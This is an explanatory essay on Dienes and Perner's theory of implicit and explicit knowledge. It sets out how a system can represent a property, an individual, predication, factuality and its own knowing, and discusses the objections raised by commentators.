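# How explicitly a system represents its own knowledge

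## What does it mean to know something implicitly?

Implicit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what people do, even though they cannot report it or do not think they have it. Psychologists study it mostly in learning, memory and perception. In a typical case, someone does better than chance on a task while saying they are guessing. Explicit knowledge is the ordinary kind, which people can state and know they have.

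In 1999 the psychologists Zoltan Dienes and Josef Perner argued in *A Theory of Implicit and Explicit Knowledge* that the two-way division between implicit and explicit knowledge is too coarse. Knowing a fact has several parts, and a person can represent some of them while leaving out others, including the fact that they know it. To work this out, they needed a definition of "implicit" that did not mention consciousness, as the definitions then in use did.

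### The older definitions

The American psychologist Arthur Reber introduced the term "implicit learning" in the 1960s. In his experiments, people memorised strings of letters that followed hidden rules. They could then sort new strings better than chance but say little about the rules. Reber counted learning as implicit when people picked up knowledge without trying to and largely without being aware of it.

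Memory researchers made much the same distinction. Schacter (1987), in *Implicit Memory*, used "explicit memory" for conscious recollection of an earlier event, and "implicit memory" for cases where an earlier event improves someone's performance on a task that does not require them to recollect it, such as completing a word fragment or reading mirror-reversed script. Reports of the phenomenon were already decades old. In 1889 the Russian physician Sergei Korsakoff described an amnesic patient who had no memory of receiving electric shocks but who, on seeing the case that held the apparatus, said that Korsakoff had probably come to electrify him. In 1911 the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède reported on an amnesic woman who refused to shake hands with him after he had pricked her with a pin, although she did not remember the pin.

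In some sense this woman knew that the hand might hurt her. By Schacter's definition, what she lacked was "conscious recollection", but this describes the case without explaining it. Schacter presented "implicit" and "explicit" as descriptions of a person's experience at the moment of retrieval, and left open whether one memory system or several lay behind them. He preferred "implicit" to "unconscious" because "unconscious" had gathered too many meanings, but his definition still relied on the idea of consciousness.

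People who know a fact consciously can usually also put it into words, use it at will and answer direct questions about it. In *Deconstructing RTK*, their reply to the commentaries on their 1999 article, Perner and Dienes (1999) say that one purpose of their analysis is to explain why consciousness and these abilities go together. They also wanted experimenters to be able to look for parts of this cluster in animals that have no language. If "explicit" simply means "conscious", the explanation is circular, and research on animals has to wait for a way of telling what they are conscious of.

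### Knowledge as a record of the world

Dienes and Perner start from the representational theory of knowledge (the "RTK" of their title). On this theory, knowing a fact means having an internal state that represents it and using that state as a record of how the world is. The use matters as much as the representation, because someone who knows that the shop is open and someone who merely wants it to be open may have representations with the same content. These representations differ in their functional role, meaning how each person uses them. The first person goes to the shop, while the second might phone to ask whether it is open.

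Many readers associate the theory with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in an inner language with words and grammar. Several commentators complained that Dienes and Perner had made knowledge too linguistic. Perner and Dienes replied that they had added the theory only when revising the article, as a framework readers would recognise, and that even a "rabid connectionist" could accept the parts they rely on. (Connectionists model the mind as a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections.) In the theory's strict form, a person knows a proposition only if they have a representation that spells out all of it. Perner and Dienes loosen this by requiring a representation but allowing it to spell out less than the person knows.

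We also need to explain what makes an internal state a representation of something. Dienes and Perner's *The metacognitive implications of the implicit-explicit distinction* begins with a town map, where paper and ink are the medium and the town is the content. It is harder to explain why a group of neurons represents a cat. The neurons may fire whenever a cat is there, but they may also fire when the person sees a skunk on a dark night. If they represented whatever set them off, their content would be "cat, or skunk on a dark night", and the person would have made no mistake. Any apparent error would widen the content in the same way, so error would be impossible. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because "or" joins the alternatives in the content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives a similar case, in which Joan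 takes a small fox for a cat.

The American philosopher Fred Dretske offered a solution, which Dienes and Perner adopt. He first defines indication so strictly that it leaves no room for error. A state indicates a cat only if there is a cat and the state, under the relevant background conditions, makes the cat's presence certain. He then says that a state represents whatever it has the *function* of indicating. Things can have functions that they fail to perform. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, and neurons whose function is to indicate cats still represent a cat when a skunk sets them off, so they misrepresent the skunk. The neurons' function comes from their history, in which evolution or learning kept that pattern of activity because it helped the animal deal with cats. A map's function comes from the intentions of the people who make and use it.

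This is one of several theories of content, and philosophers dispute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes doubts about whether science can account for functions without assuming purposes. It also describes a rival view on which a part's function is what it now contributes to the larger system. Defenders of the historical view answer that the rival cannot properly explain malfunction, which Dretske's theory relies on. Dienes and Perner call the approach persuasive and build on it without trying to settle the dispute, so their definitions of explicit and implicit depend on whether its notion of function is sound.

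### The animal detector and the bee

A system's state can carry information only if the system has at least two possible states, such as one for "cat" and another for "not a cat" or "not sure". Dienes and Perner build on this requirement to define explicit representation. A system represents a content explicitly if it has an internal state whose function is to indicate that content, and a different state to indicate a different content. A content is implicit if it is part of what the representation conveys but no internal distinction corresponds to it.

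Their example is a device that goes into a "cat" state when a cat is in front of its sensors and a "dog" state when a dog is. It therefore represents the kind of animal explicitly. The "cat" state's function is to indicate that the particular animal in front of the device is a cat, but nothing inside the device corresponds to "this one" as opposed to "that one", since any cat would put it into the same state. So the device represents only implicitly that this particular animal is a cat.

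For example, a returning honeybee dances to direct other bees to nectar. The angle of the dance varies with the direction of the nectar, so the dance represents direction explicitly. It represents only implicitly that the bees will find nectar there, because no feature of the dance changes to distinguish nectar from something else.

A content must pass two tests to count as implicit: the representation must convey it, and the system must lack a state that varies with it. The animal detector has no states for the cat's age, but the age is absent rather than implicit in its "cat" state, because the device isn't meant to indicate age. The second test is fairly clear, at least in principle. If an engineer added a second sensor and a marker for left and right, "this one rather than that one" would become explicit. Most of the problems with the definition come from the first test.

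None of this requires consciousness. A map represents a town without being conscious, and Dienes and Perner see no reason in advance why a robot that was conscious of some things should be conscious of everything its circuits represent. They do connect their most explicit kind of knowledge with consciousness, both there and in *When knowledge is unconscious because of conscious knowledge and vice versa*, but they need a separate theory of consciousness to do so.

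### Where implicit content comes from

The 1999 article distinguishes two reasons why a representation can convey more than it spells out. One is its functional role. A speaker who asserts "The present king of France is bald" conveys that France has a king, though no word in the sentence states it, because the assertion can inform people about the world only if there is such a king. A novelist could open a story with the same words without conveying that France has a king. Similarly, the animal detector's "cat" state is about this animal because of how the device works and what people use it for.

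Functional role can itself be implicit or explicit. Perner and Dienes imagine a robot, run by a connectionist network, that learns to reach a goal. If it has to relearn much of the layout whenever the goal changes, it doesn't represent the place separately from the goal, and nothing inside it distinguishes how things are from how they should be. A system that can combine one map with many goals must have some internal marker that distinguishes the map from the goals. Perner and Dienes think that rats probably have such a marker, citing goal-devaluation studies, in which experimenters make a food less attractive and see whether the animals stop working for it.

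The other source is conceptual structure. Someone who says "He is a bachelor" conveys that the man is male and unmarried. Similarly, a person might classify someone as a bachelor using a single internal state, with no separate states for "male" and "unmarried". One commentator, Overskeid, denied that this could happen, arguing that anyone who represents a compound property also represents its components. Perner and Dienes answer with a 1995 experiment by Roberts and McLeod. People learned to recognise members of a category such as "triangle and red", then had to pick out the shapes that could belong to it from displays without colour. Those who had learned with full attention still picked out the triangles, but those who had learned with their attention diverted did rather poorly. They seem to have represented "triangle" only as part of "triangle and red". The result counts against Overskeid's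 general claim, though a two-part laboratory category is quite different from a concept like "bachelor".

The psychologist James Hampton raised a harder problem. Every bachelor is male, and every bachelor also has cells that contain DNA. If knowing that someone is a bachelor means implicitly knowing whatever must be true of bachelors, then people in the Middle Ages implicitly knew about DNA. Perner and Dienes agree that this would go too far, and answer that supporting facts count only if they are "necessary for the explicit part to have the meaning it has". Logical consequences do not count either, so a mathematician who knows Peano's axioms for arithmetic does not thereby implicitly know all their theorems.

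This answer leaves open which facts are necessary for meaning. Philosophers once drew the line between analytic truths (true by meaning alone) and synthetic ones (true because of how the world is), but W. V. Quine attacked that distinction in 1951 and it has been in poor repute since. In a footnote, Perner and Dienes suggest instead that the implicit facts are those that need to hold only in nearby possible worlds, meaning situations fairly like the actual one, for the representation to mean what it does. Laws of biology hold even in quite distant worlds, and if they failed, far more would change than the meaning of "bachelor". Perner and Dienes admit that, as far as they can tell, the question is unsolved, and that for now they have only linguistic intuition to go on.

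Intuition is weak support here. Hampton also pointed out that people give idiosyncratic answers when asked what their concepts contain, and that their answers are inconsistent across tasks. Perner and Dienes accept this and argue that people cannot consult a concept's structure consistently because much of it is implicit. If they are right, intuition is least reliable for the contents it was supposed to identify. Hampton's objection therefore stands for implicitness through conceptual structure.

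This problem does less damage to the rest of the theory, because the parts of knowledge that Dienes and Perner most want to distinguish become implicit through functional role. These parts are that a property belongs to a particular individual, that this is a fact, and that someone knows it. What a "cat" state leaves implicit about the animal it represents depends on the state's function, so the meaning of the word "cat" does not have to settle it. Functions can also be unclear. For example, it takes an argument to show that the bee dance is about nectar, and Dienes and Perner rely on the philosopher Ruth Millikan for that claim.

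The psychologist Richard Carlson objected to the word "represented". He argued that if nothing inside the detector corresponds to "this animal", the detector does not represent this animal at all. An observer who knows how the device works can supply the missing part, but it is not available to the device. Carlson and other commentators further concluded that implicit knowledge, defined this way, could have no effects.

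Perner and Dienes reject that conclusion. Implicit knowledge always includes something explicit, such as the "cat" state, and that state has effects. A person in it smiles, whereas a person in the "lion" state runs. It has fewer effects than more explicit knowledge would, because the system has fewer distinctions to act on. They argue that the implicit part matters too, because this particular cat caused the state and the smile would be out of place without a real cat there. In their summary, the explicit part has its causal effects through distinctions inside the system, and the implicit part has its effects through the surroundings.

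This answers the objection that implicit knowledge is inert, but it does not quite answer Carlson's point. Carlson could agree that the cat caused the state and made the smile appropriate, and still say that the cat did so from outside, without the subject representing which cat it was. The remaining disagreement is largely about how broadly to use a word. Both sides agree that the system would have gone into the same state for a different cat, which an experimenter can test.

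Perner and Dienes took Carlson's advice on where to begin. Their 1999 article started with an adult who can say "I know that this is a cat" and broke that knowledge into parts. Their reply starts with a state that represents only "cat" explicitly and adds the other parts to it.

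## Which parts of a known fact can be represented, and in what order?

A state that represents only "cat" picks out a property. Someone who knows that this is a cat also knows that a particular animal has the property. Philosophers write such a fact as Fb, where F is the property and b is the individual, and call the attribution of F to b predication. The fact also holds at a certain time, and it is real rather than supposed or pretended. The 1999 article calls this last feature factuality. The person who knows the fact and their attitude of knowing it are additional to these features and raise separate problems.

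Dienes and Perner claim that a system cannot make these parts explicit in just any combination, because some depend on others. They say they mainly aimed to list the parts, and that the order began as an intuition, which they tried to turn into a partial hierarchy. An objection could therefore overturn some of the order without affecting the list.

### A property without anything that has it

Suppose someone installs the animal detector beside a pet door. Its "cat" state opens the door and its "dog" state keeps the door shut. This works well as long as animals come one at a time, because then only one animal could be the cat.

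The British philosopher P. F. Strawson described a game with the same structure in his book *Individuals* (1959). In this "naming game", a player who sees a duck says "duck", and a player who sees a ball says "ball". Although the player says only "duck", anyone who knows the game learns that the thing in front of the player is a duck, because the setting connects the word to the thing. Dienes and Perner use the game to argue that a system can know Fb while representing only F explicitly.

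Two commentators, Westerberg and Marsolek, denied this. They argued that the player has to represent that "cat" applies to this particular animal. They also argued that, in experiments where a colour word flashes up too briefly for people to notice it, anyone who names the word correctly must represent which word appeared on that trial. Perner and Dienes replied that people can beat chance without doing so. The flash makes the word more likely to come to mind, so a person who says the first word that comes to mind will often be right. They may then conclude that this was the word on the screen, but they infer this some time after perceiving the word.

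This is a good answer for guessing. The argument only needs the claim that representing a property on its own is enough to play the naming game. If so, an experimenter can't infer from correct answers that the player represents anything more. The argument doesn't show that ordinary players represent only the property, and an adult who says "duck" could surely point to the duck.

Dienes and Perner add that such a state counts as knowledge only if it leads the system to respond reliably and appropriately to the thing it is about. It can do this only in a setting that supplies the parts of the fact that the state doesn't represent. If two animals come to the pet door together, for example, the "cat" state no longer gives the device knowledge about either of them.

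### Which animal, and what links it to the property

Now suppose the door has two flaps, with a cat at one and a dog at the other. The device goes into its "cat" and "dog" states at once, and has no basis for opening one flap rather than the other. An engineer could add "left" and "right" states, which would give the device a way to represent the animals as individuals, by their location. But with all four states active, the device is in the same overall condition whichever side the cat is on. It also needs something that links "cat" to "left" or "right".

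One simple solution is to build four compound states: "cat on the left", "cat on the right", "dog on the left" and "dog on the right". The device would then open the correct flap, but it would have no single state for the left-hand animal that it could reuse for other purposes. To register that the animal on the left was wet, for example, it would need more compound states. Perner and Dienes think that early vision works somewhat like this. It has many representations, each of a feature at a location, but no single representation of the location, so it does not represent the individual explicitly. Later stages of processing can still link the features to one object.

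In the full version, "left" and "cat" are separate states that the device can recombine, and a link joins them on each occasion. Such a device can collect several facts about one animal. It can also run into contradictions, because "the one on the left is a cat" and "the one on the left is a dog" can't both be true, whereas "cat" and "dog" can be active together without conflict. Perner and Dienes cite Evans for the connection between predication and truth in this classical sense, which allows contradictions to be derived.

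To explain why predication depends on the property, Perner and Dienes consider what would happen if part of the information were lost on its way through the brain. If the link between "cat" and the individual were lost but "cat" survived, "cat" could still affect what the person did. If only the link survived, there would be nothing for it to attach to the individual, and they find it hard to imagine what effect it could have. This argument rests on what they can imagine, but it seems right, because a link has to connect something.

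Predication does not depend on the individual in the same way. The 1999 article allows a system to represent the property and the predication explicitly while leaving the individual implicit. For example, a device might distinguish "something here is a cat" from a "cat" state merely triggered by a related word, yet have no states that distinguish one animal from another. Similarly, someone who says "There's a mouse in the kitchen" attributes being a mouse to something but may have no idea which mouse it is.

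The article ruled out the opposite arrangement, where the individual is explicit and the property is implicit, but Barber, another commentator, gave an example of it. In Barber's version of the naming game, a spotlight picks out one of several individuals at each turn, and the player names that individual, saying "Anna" and then "Tom". Saying "Anna" conveys that Anna is in the spotlight. The player represents Anna explicitly but makes no internal distinction between being in the spotlight and being out of it.

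Perner and Dienes call this an "intriguing counterexample" but reply that it seems to work only for special properties. Being in the spotlight is more a relation between Anna and the players than a property of Anna, and the player can leave it implicit because the light makes the player attend to her. They add that an asymmetry remains, because to identify Anna at all, the player has to explicitly represent some property that distinguishes her from the others, such as the look of her face.

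The second point is correct, but the original rule still fails. The rule was about the property that the knowledge concerns, the F in Fb, which in Barber's game is being in the spotlight. The player represents Anna's face explicitly and leaves the spotlight implicit, which the rule said could not happen. The exception is also wider than Perner and Dienes suggest. A porter who writes down the name of everyone who enters a building conveys that they have entered without needing to write "entered". The same is true of any property that brings individuals to a system's attention one by one.

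Even the bee dance, in which only the direction is explicit, can be read as having Barber's structure if the individual is the place and the property is having nectar. If the individual is instead the nectar and the property is its direction, the dance fits the original rule. The bees behave the same way under both descriptions, so for simple systems the division into individual and property may come from the sentence an observer uses to describe them.

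### Is predication only a feature of language?

The linguist Carstairs-McCarthy (1999), in *Explicitness and predication*, argued that predication is basically a linguistic notion, so a scheme that ties explicit knowledge of facts to it makes it difficult to credit animals with such knowledge. Yet there was growing evidence that apes have a sophisticated understanding of their social world, which implies that they mentally represent events and clearly distinguish the participants. Carstairs-McCarthy wanted a formulation less dependent on syntax "as it happens to have evolved in humans".

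Perner and Dienes accept that they started from ordinary language, but say that this is hard to avoid, since even behaviourists describe a rat as pressing a lever or jumping through a hoop. They argue that predication doesn't need language, only enough internal structure to link a predicate to a subject. The predicate could be an image instead of a word, such as the detailed impression by which we recognise a face that we could never fully describe. They conclude that if an animal can bind variables, that is, fill a slot like "the one on the left" with different values on different occasions, it must be capable of predication.

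This answers the charge that the scheme excludes animals, because the two-flap problem involves no words and an experimenter could give an animal a version of it. The apes raise a further difficulty. When one ape grooms another, it matters which is grooming which, but Fb has room for only one individual. The scheme can be extended to such events, because one can still ask whether an animal's internal state would differ if the two apes swapped roles. The answer would show whether the animal represents the roles explicitly, and it would not depend on how English divides a sentence into subject and predicate.

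Perception poses a more stubborn problem. Some philosophers think that perceptual experience has "nonconceptual" content, which a person can have without having the concepts we would use to describe it. Perner and Dienes discuss Adrian Cussins's view that this content need not respect the boundaries between objects, so that nobody can attribute it to an object or call it true or false. If people were also conscious of such content and could use it at will, this would contradict Dienes and Perner's claim that consciousness and voluntary use both need explicit predication. They note that other theorists, including Chrisley and Bermúdez, think nonconceptual content can be true or false, and on those views the problem goes away. Perner and Dienes don't argue separately against Cussins, so this part of the order depends on an unresolved dispute about perception.

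### Whether it is real, and when

The detector now links "cat" to "left". If the link stays in place after the cat has gone, the detector will keep opening the left flap. The engineer could make it erase each record when the scene changes, but then it could not learn from earlier visits, for example that the cat comes in the morning. To keep old records without acting on them as if they were current, the detector needs a marker that distinguishes "now" from "earlier". Dienes and Perner think human memory has the same requirement, because a person must represent an event as having happened in the past in order to recollect it.

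Factuality needs a marker for a similar reason, and pretence is the clearest case. A child who holds a banana to her ear and talks into it represents the banana, the property of being a telephone, and the predication that links them. A child who had mistaken the banana for a telephone would represent the same three things. But the pretending child doesn't end up confused about bananas, so something besides these three must keep "this banana is a telephone" apart from the things she takes to be true.

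The detector would have the same problem if it had to plan. It might work out what would happen if a dog came to the left flap. Without a marker for suppositions, it would lock the flap against a dog that wasn't there.

The connectionist robot didn't distinguish facts from goals, but rats probably do. Perner and Dienes point out that a system with only this distinction can believe something or want it, but can't merely think of it. They mention one "degenerate" exception, a property that the system hasn't linked to anything. For example, a stray "cat" state doesn't describe a fact, but it isn't quite fiction either.

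Philosophers often talk as if the mind had a "belief box" and a "desire box", where a box is just a way of using whatever is in it. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed adding the missing distinction with a third box, for possible worlds. On their proposal, the child puts "the banana is a telephone" in the third box and acts accordingly, and she doesn't need to know that she is pretending.

Perner and Dienes agree that this is possible but doubt that children work this way. They argue that desires can be unconscious, so if pretence were simply another box, people should sometimes pretend without realising it, which doesn't seem to happen. They also cite Jean Piaget, who took a pretending infant's "knowing smile" as a sign of awareness of pretending. They therefore put the marker inside the belief box, so the child believes that, in pretence, the banana is a telephone. Markers for past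 and present would go in the same place. This fits some evidence that children begin to pretend at about the age when they can use an earlier state of affairs to work out where a hidden object has gone.

On this view, the child's knowledge of the difference between real and pretend would be a belief from the start, not merely an ability. The evidence for this is thin. An infant may smile because the game is fun, not because she believes it is pretend, and adults' impressions of their own pretending are a weak guide to a one-year-old's. The case that the child's mind marks pretend as different from real in some way is much stronger than the case that it stores this marker as a belief.

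### Can any content make a thought factual?

The philosopher Gregory Currie objected to the idea that a system could represent factuality as one more part of a thought's content. The sentence "The present king of France is bald" can be an assertion or the opening line of a novel, depending on how someone uses it. Adding words would not turn the novelist's version into an assertion, because a novel could contain those words too. If the novelist wrote "It is a fact that the present king of France is bald", the sentence would be just as fictional.

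Perner and Dienes agree that content alone can't make factuality explicit. But they argue that a system which uses its representations in two ways must have some internal difference that controls which way it uses each one. That difference also sorts the representations into facts and non-facts, so it counts as explicitly representing factuality, at least in the minimal sense in which "cat" explicitly represents a property.

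The "fact" marker plausibly has the function of indicating how the world is, as the definition of explicit representation requires. One could object that it only steers behaviour, which is different from indicating. But a marker that came on regardless of the facts would be useless for steering, so evolution or learning would have kept it partly because it went along with them.

However, Currie's point applies again if the marker is inside the belief box, where Perner and Dienes want it for pretence. The child then believes "it is only pretence that this is a telephone", and something must make her take this second thought to be true. Another marker would raise the same problem, so at some point the system must use a representation as true without a marker inside it that says so. A system can therefore make factuality explicit for particular thoughts, but the outermost layer always gets its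 status from use. The hierarchy can accommodate this, as long as explicit factuality means a marker that affects how the system uses a representation, and not an extra clause that is enough by itself to make the system take it as true.

Two other commentators, Nichols and Uller, suggested that a system might represent factuality explicitly with almost no extra work, by following a standard rule that whenever it believes p, it may add "it is a fact that p". Perner and Dienes reply that this rule is useless in a system that distinguishes only facts from goals, because such a system already treats everything it believes as fact. In a system that can also entertain fictions, the rule would be dangerous because it would mark as fact any proposition that had no marker either way. If perceiving p has caused an unmarked proposition in the right way, that proposition is still knowledge, but its factuality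 is implicit.

### The combinations that remain

If we set aside cases like Barber's, an explicit individual and explicit predication each require an explicit property. Explicit time and factuality require explicit predication, because they concern when something had a property, or whether it really did. The table applies these rules to the detector and also follows Dienes and Perner's later chapter, which adds time and factuality only once the system represents the whole proposition, including the individual.

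| Property | Individual | Predication | Time and factuality | What the detector's internal states distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| explicit | implicit | implicit | implicit | "cat" from "dog" |
| explicit | explicit | implicit | implicit | "cat" from "dog" and "left" from "right", with no link between them |
| explicit | implicit | explicit | implicit | "something here is a cat" from a stray "cat" |
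| explicit | explicit | explicit | implicit | "the one on the left is a cat" from "the one on the right is a cat" |
| explicit | explicit | explicit | explicit | "the one on the left really is a cat now" from the same thing earlier, or as a supposition |

The last step seems less secure than the others. Someone can think "it really is raining", as opposed to imagining rain, without picking out any individual that has the property of raining. This suggests that a system could mark something as a fact while leaving the individual implicit. The argument from pretence wouldn't rule this out, since a child can pretend that it's raining as easily as she can pretend that a banana is a telephone. It seems better to treat the individual's place in the last row as the usual case than as a logical requirement.

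### A rule as a statement and as a procedure

The same analysis applies to general knowledge. In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers argued about whether to give programs knowledge as statements or as procedures. The 1999 article uses the example "all humans are mortal". One program could store this as a statement: for every x, if x is human, then x is mortal. Another could have a procedure that goes through its records and, whenever it finds that something is human, adds that it is mortal.

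If someone enters "Socrates is human", both programs will produce "Socrates is mortal". They come apart on other tasks:

- A user could ask whether all humans are mortal. The first program can look up the statement. The second has nothing to look up, although it could test its procedure on an invented human and see what comes out.
- The programs might get a record of an immortal being. With ordinary rules of logic, the first can work out that this being isn't human. The second does nothing, because its procedure runs only from "human" to "mortal".
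- The first program can attach a marker to the statement, for example to suppose for the sake of argument that it is false. The second would have to switch off or rewrite part of itself.

The procedure may well be faster, because it doesn't need to search for the relevant statement or work out how to apply it.

Both programs explicitly represent that Socrates is mortal, but only the first explicitly represents that all humans are. The second leaves this generalisation implicit, because its procedure gives correct results only if humans are mortal, but it has no state that would differ if they weren't. Psychologists call the first program's knowledge of the generalisation declarative and the second's procedural. On Dienes and Perner's account, declarative knowledge makes predication and factuality explicit because it declares that something is so, while procedural knowledge leaves them implicit.

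A procedure can still have a complete fact as its content. Dienes and Perner give the example of a calculator with the rule "if 5 × 6, then show 30". The rule attributes the property of being 30 to the result of 5 × 6, even though the calculator doesn't separately represent this as a fact about arithmetic.

Perner and Dienes apply the distinction between procedural and declarative knowledge to the markers themselves. A marker that keeps facts apart from goals gives the system only procedural knowledge of the difference, because the system treats the two differently without representing that one of them is a fact. The knowledge becomes declarative when the system believes that something is a fact. "Explicit factuality" can therefore refer to a working marker or to a belief about what is factual, and the second is much more demanding.

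### Does a system with a marker understand facts?

A later debate about children depends on this difference. Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler argued that children under about four explain people's actions by facts alone. If someone goes to a box to fetch a toy, young children think the person goes there because the toy is in the box. They don't consider that the person might only believe it is there. If this view is right, children can think about facts before they can think about beliefs.

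Glauer and Hildebrandt argue in *No facts without perspectives* that this is impossible. They distinguish two ways of referring to a fact. When a thermostat flips a switch because the room is at 35 °C, it refers to that fact in a weak sense, which they call *de re*. To refer to a fact *de dicto*, a system must itself divide the world into objects and properties, and into what is true and what is false. They accept that it could do this without being able to state the rules it was following. They think only *de dicto* reference can explain how a child thinks.

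They then ask what someone must grasp in order to understand the sentence "This apple over here is green":

1. The speaker's "here" is another person's "there". To know which apple the sentence is about, one has to understand that people can refer to the same object from different positions. Glauer and Hildebrandt call this spatial perspective.
2. One can understand the sentence without believing it. So one has to be able to consider the apple's being green as something that may or may not be so. They call this doxastic perspective, from the Greek word for belief.
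3. Putting these together, one has to understand that the sentence could be true or false as said from someone else's position, and therefore that someone else could be wrong. Psychologists usually treat this as the mark of understanding beliefs, and children begin to pass tests of it at around four or five.

If the argument is sound, it affects the hierarchy as well as Perner's later theory. A child would need some grasp of people's attitudes to facts to represent something as a fact, so factuality would not be a separate, earlier level.

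The argument is weakest in the move from its second step to its third. Glauer and Hildebrandt say that anyone who considers a state of affairs thereby considers a possible belief, since states of affairs are what beliefs are about. But a child who considers the banana's being a telephone is thinking about the banana. Someone could believe that the banana is a telephone, but the child need not be thinking of anyone as believing it. The first step also relies on sentences with words like "here" and "this", and a system doesn't need such sentences if it identifies objects in some other way. The detector's "left" state works without any representation of what is to somebody else's left.

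Still, their distinction is a useful warning about the word "fact". A system can separate what is real from what is supposed without having the rest of the adult concept of a fact, such as the idea that a fact holds whatever anyone thinks about it. Perner and Dienes's argument from pretence supports the claim that a pretending child can do the first, but it doesn't show that the child has the full adult concept, which the hierarchy doesn't require.

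The philosopher Uwe Peters reaches a compatible conclusion in *Objectivity, perceptual constancy, and teleology in young children* (2022), which considers the objection that nobody can represent the world objectively without representing what objectivity is, something three-year-olds can't yet do. Peters answers by appealing to perceptual constancy. For example, a sheet of paper still looks white as the room gets darker, although much less light reaches the eye. The visual system can separate a lasting feature of the paper from the changing stimulation without representing the difference between objective and subjective. Peters uses such cases to distinguish several kinds of objectivity, of which young children may have some and lack others. In Dienes and Perner's terms, constancy could give a child accurate knowledge of the paper's colour even if the child had no marker for factuality.

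## What does it take to represent that one knows?

A system can represent as a fact that the animal on the left is a cat without representing that anyone knows this, because the fact is only about the cat and knowing is a relation between a knower and a fact. Philosophers call such relations attitudes, which also include believing, wanting and guessing. To explain how a system could represent its own attitude of knowing, Dienes and Perner first had to say what knowing is.

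### When a representation counts as knowledge

The 1999 article sets four conditions. A representation R counts as a system's knowledge if:

- the system has R;
- R is accurate;
- the system takes R as accurate;
- R has a proper cause.

Someone who mistakes a skunk for a cat takes their representation as accurate, but it is wrong. If someone only imagines a cat behind the door and there happens to be one, their representation is accurate, but they don't take it as accurate. The last condition rules out luck. If a clock stopped at noon yesterday and someone glances at it at noon today, they form a true belief about the time but don't know the time, because the clock would have given them the same belief at any hour.

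Smith (1999), in *Representation and knowledge are not the same thing*, objected that these conditions conflate two standard theories of knowledge. On a causal theory, people know something when the facts caused their belief in a suitable way. On the other, which Perner and Dienes call logical or foundational, knowledge depends on the proposition being true and the person having a justification for believing it. Smith concluded that if the conditions are inadequate, so is Dienes and Perner's account of explicit knowledge, because it pairs each condition with something a system could represent.

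Perner and Dienes reply that they did not confuse the theories. Their conditions mainly follow the causal theory, and remarks in parentheses show how each condition would read under the other theory, as in "R is accurate (true)". Readers can hold either theory. Perner and Dienes add that it is difficult to see how any particular choice of conditions would undermine the distinction between implicit and explicit.

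That seems right about the distinction. If a condition needs correcting, so does the item paired with it, but one can still ask which of the corrected conditions a system represents. But the choice of theory matters for the last condition. Someone who works out that 17 is prime by trying to divide it knows this because the reasoning is sound, and the number 17 did nothing to cause the belief. Smith complained that the account leaves out the link between true reasoning and knowledge. Dienes and Perner could count sound reasoning as a proper cause, but "I saw it" and "it follows from what I know" are very different things for a system to represent about itself.

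### Meeting the conditions without representing them

The animal detector takes its record of the cat as accurate simply by opening the flap. It doesn't need to represent the record to do this. In general, a system can meet all four conditions without representing that it meets them.

Perner and Dienes, in *How to Assess Metacognition in Infants and Animals?*, use the example of a meeting. To predict whether a colleague will come, you have to represent whether she knows about it, but to predict whether you will go yourself, you only have to know that the meeting is taking place. The prediction gains nothing if you also represent that you know this.

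A system may also respond to its own ignorance without representing that it is ignorant. In a 2001 experiment by Call and Carpenter, chimpanzees and children aged two and a half chose between several tubes, one of which held bait. They could peek through the tubes before choosing, and did so more often when they hadn't seen which tube held the bait. Perner and Dienes point out that a lack of knowledge could lead directly to searching, just as knowledge leads directly to a choice, and ask how it would help the animal to also know that it doesn't know.

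Asking children directly doesn't settle whether they represent their own knowledge. According to *Metacognition of Ignorance*, a conference abstract, children often answer with a guess when asked whether they know what is in a box. Before the age of about four to six, they can't say whether they know or are guessing. They may be unaware of the difference, or may only have trouble with words like "know".

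### Four things to represent about a representation

A metarepresentation is a representation of a representation. The thought "this is a cat" is about an animal, and the thought "that thought is accurate" is about a thought. Dienes and Perner match one metarepresentation to each condition for knowledge:

- (0) R is present.
- (1) R is accurate.
- (2) R is taken as accurate.
- (3) R was properly caused.

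The last three can each occur without the others. Suppose a teacher is marking a mathematics test. If one pupil has ticked the right box on a multiple-choice question, the teacher can represent that the answer is accurate, as in (1), without knowing whether the pupil believed it or how the pupil got it. If another pupil argues passionately for an answer that the teacher hasn't checked, the teacher represents only that the pupil takes it as accurate, as in (2). A third pupil has used the correct method but written "not sure" beside the result. Before checking the arithmetic, the teacher can represent that this answer came from a proper source, as in (3), without representing it as accurate, and while believing that the pupil doubts it.

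"R is accurate" resembles the factuality marker, since R is accurate exactly when what it represents is a fact. But "It is a fact that this is a cat" is about a cat, not a representation, so a system could represent it without having any idea that representations exist. This leaves open how easily someone who represents the fact can infer that they know it.

### Whose representation it is

The teacher's thoughts are about other people's answers. A system can also monitor its own representations without representing that they are its own. Suppose an engineer gives the animal detector a monitor that compares each record with the output of a second camera and flags the record as reliable or unreliable. The flag represents accuracy explicitly. But the monitor leaves the holder of the records implicit, because it inspects only one detector's records and so has no state that would differ if they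 belonged to another detector.

In a note to the 1999 article, Dienes and Perner add versions in which the knower is explicit:

- (0s) I have R.
- (1s) The R that I have is accurate.
- (2s) I take R as accurate.
- (3s) The R that I have was properly caused.

Adding the knower creates new logical connections. The teacher can consistently think "the pupil takes this answer as accurate, but it is wrong". But nobody can rationally think "I take this to be a cat, but it isn't one" about their own current belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out how odd such statements are. So a rational agent that accepts (2s) must also accept (1s). Conversely, an agent that judges its own representation to be accurate is taking it as accurate, and only has to notice this to arrive at (2s). Each of (1s), (2s) and (3s) also implies (0s), since I can't judge a representation of mine without accepting that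 I have it.

Someone who represents (3s) usually represents the others too, because if I think that my representation came from a reliable process that worked properly this time, I have good reason to accept it. But someone can represent the others without (3s). Dienes and Perner note that people justify saying "I know" by describing their reasoning, recalling a trusted authority telling them, or connecting the knowledge to something they perceived, but that a person may also have no idea why they know something and "just insist" that they do. This person accepts that their representation is accurate, and that they take it to be accurate, without representing where it came from.

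If a proper cause is part of knowing, such a person seems to represent only that they have a true belief, not that they *know*. However, they may think that the belief has some good source without being able to name it. Someone who is certain that Canberra is the capital of Australia presumably thinks that they read or heard it somewhere. That is a vague version of (3s), and it seems to be enough for the ordinary use of "I know".

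These connections describe what a rational agent would be committed to, but a real system may not form every representation that follows from the ones it has. An experimenter who finds one representation would still have to test for the others.

### From "cat" to "I know"

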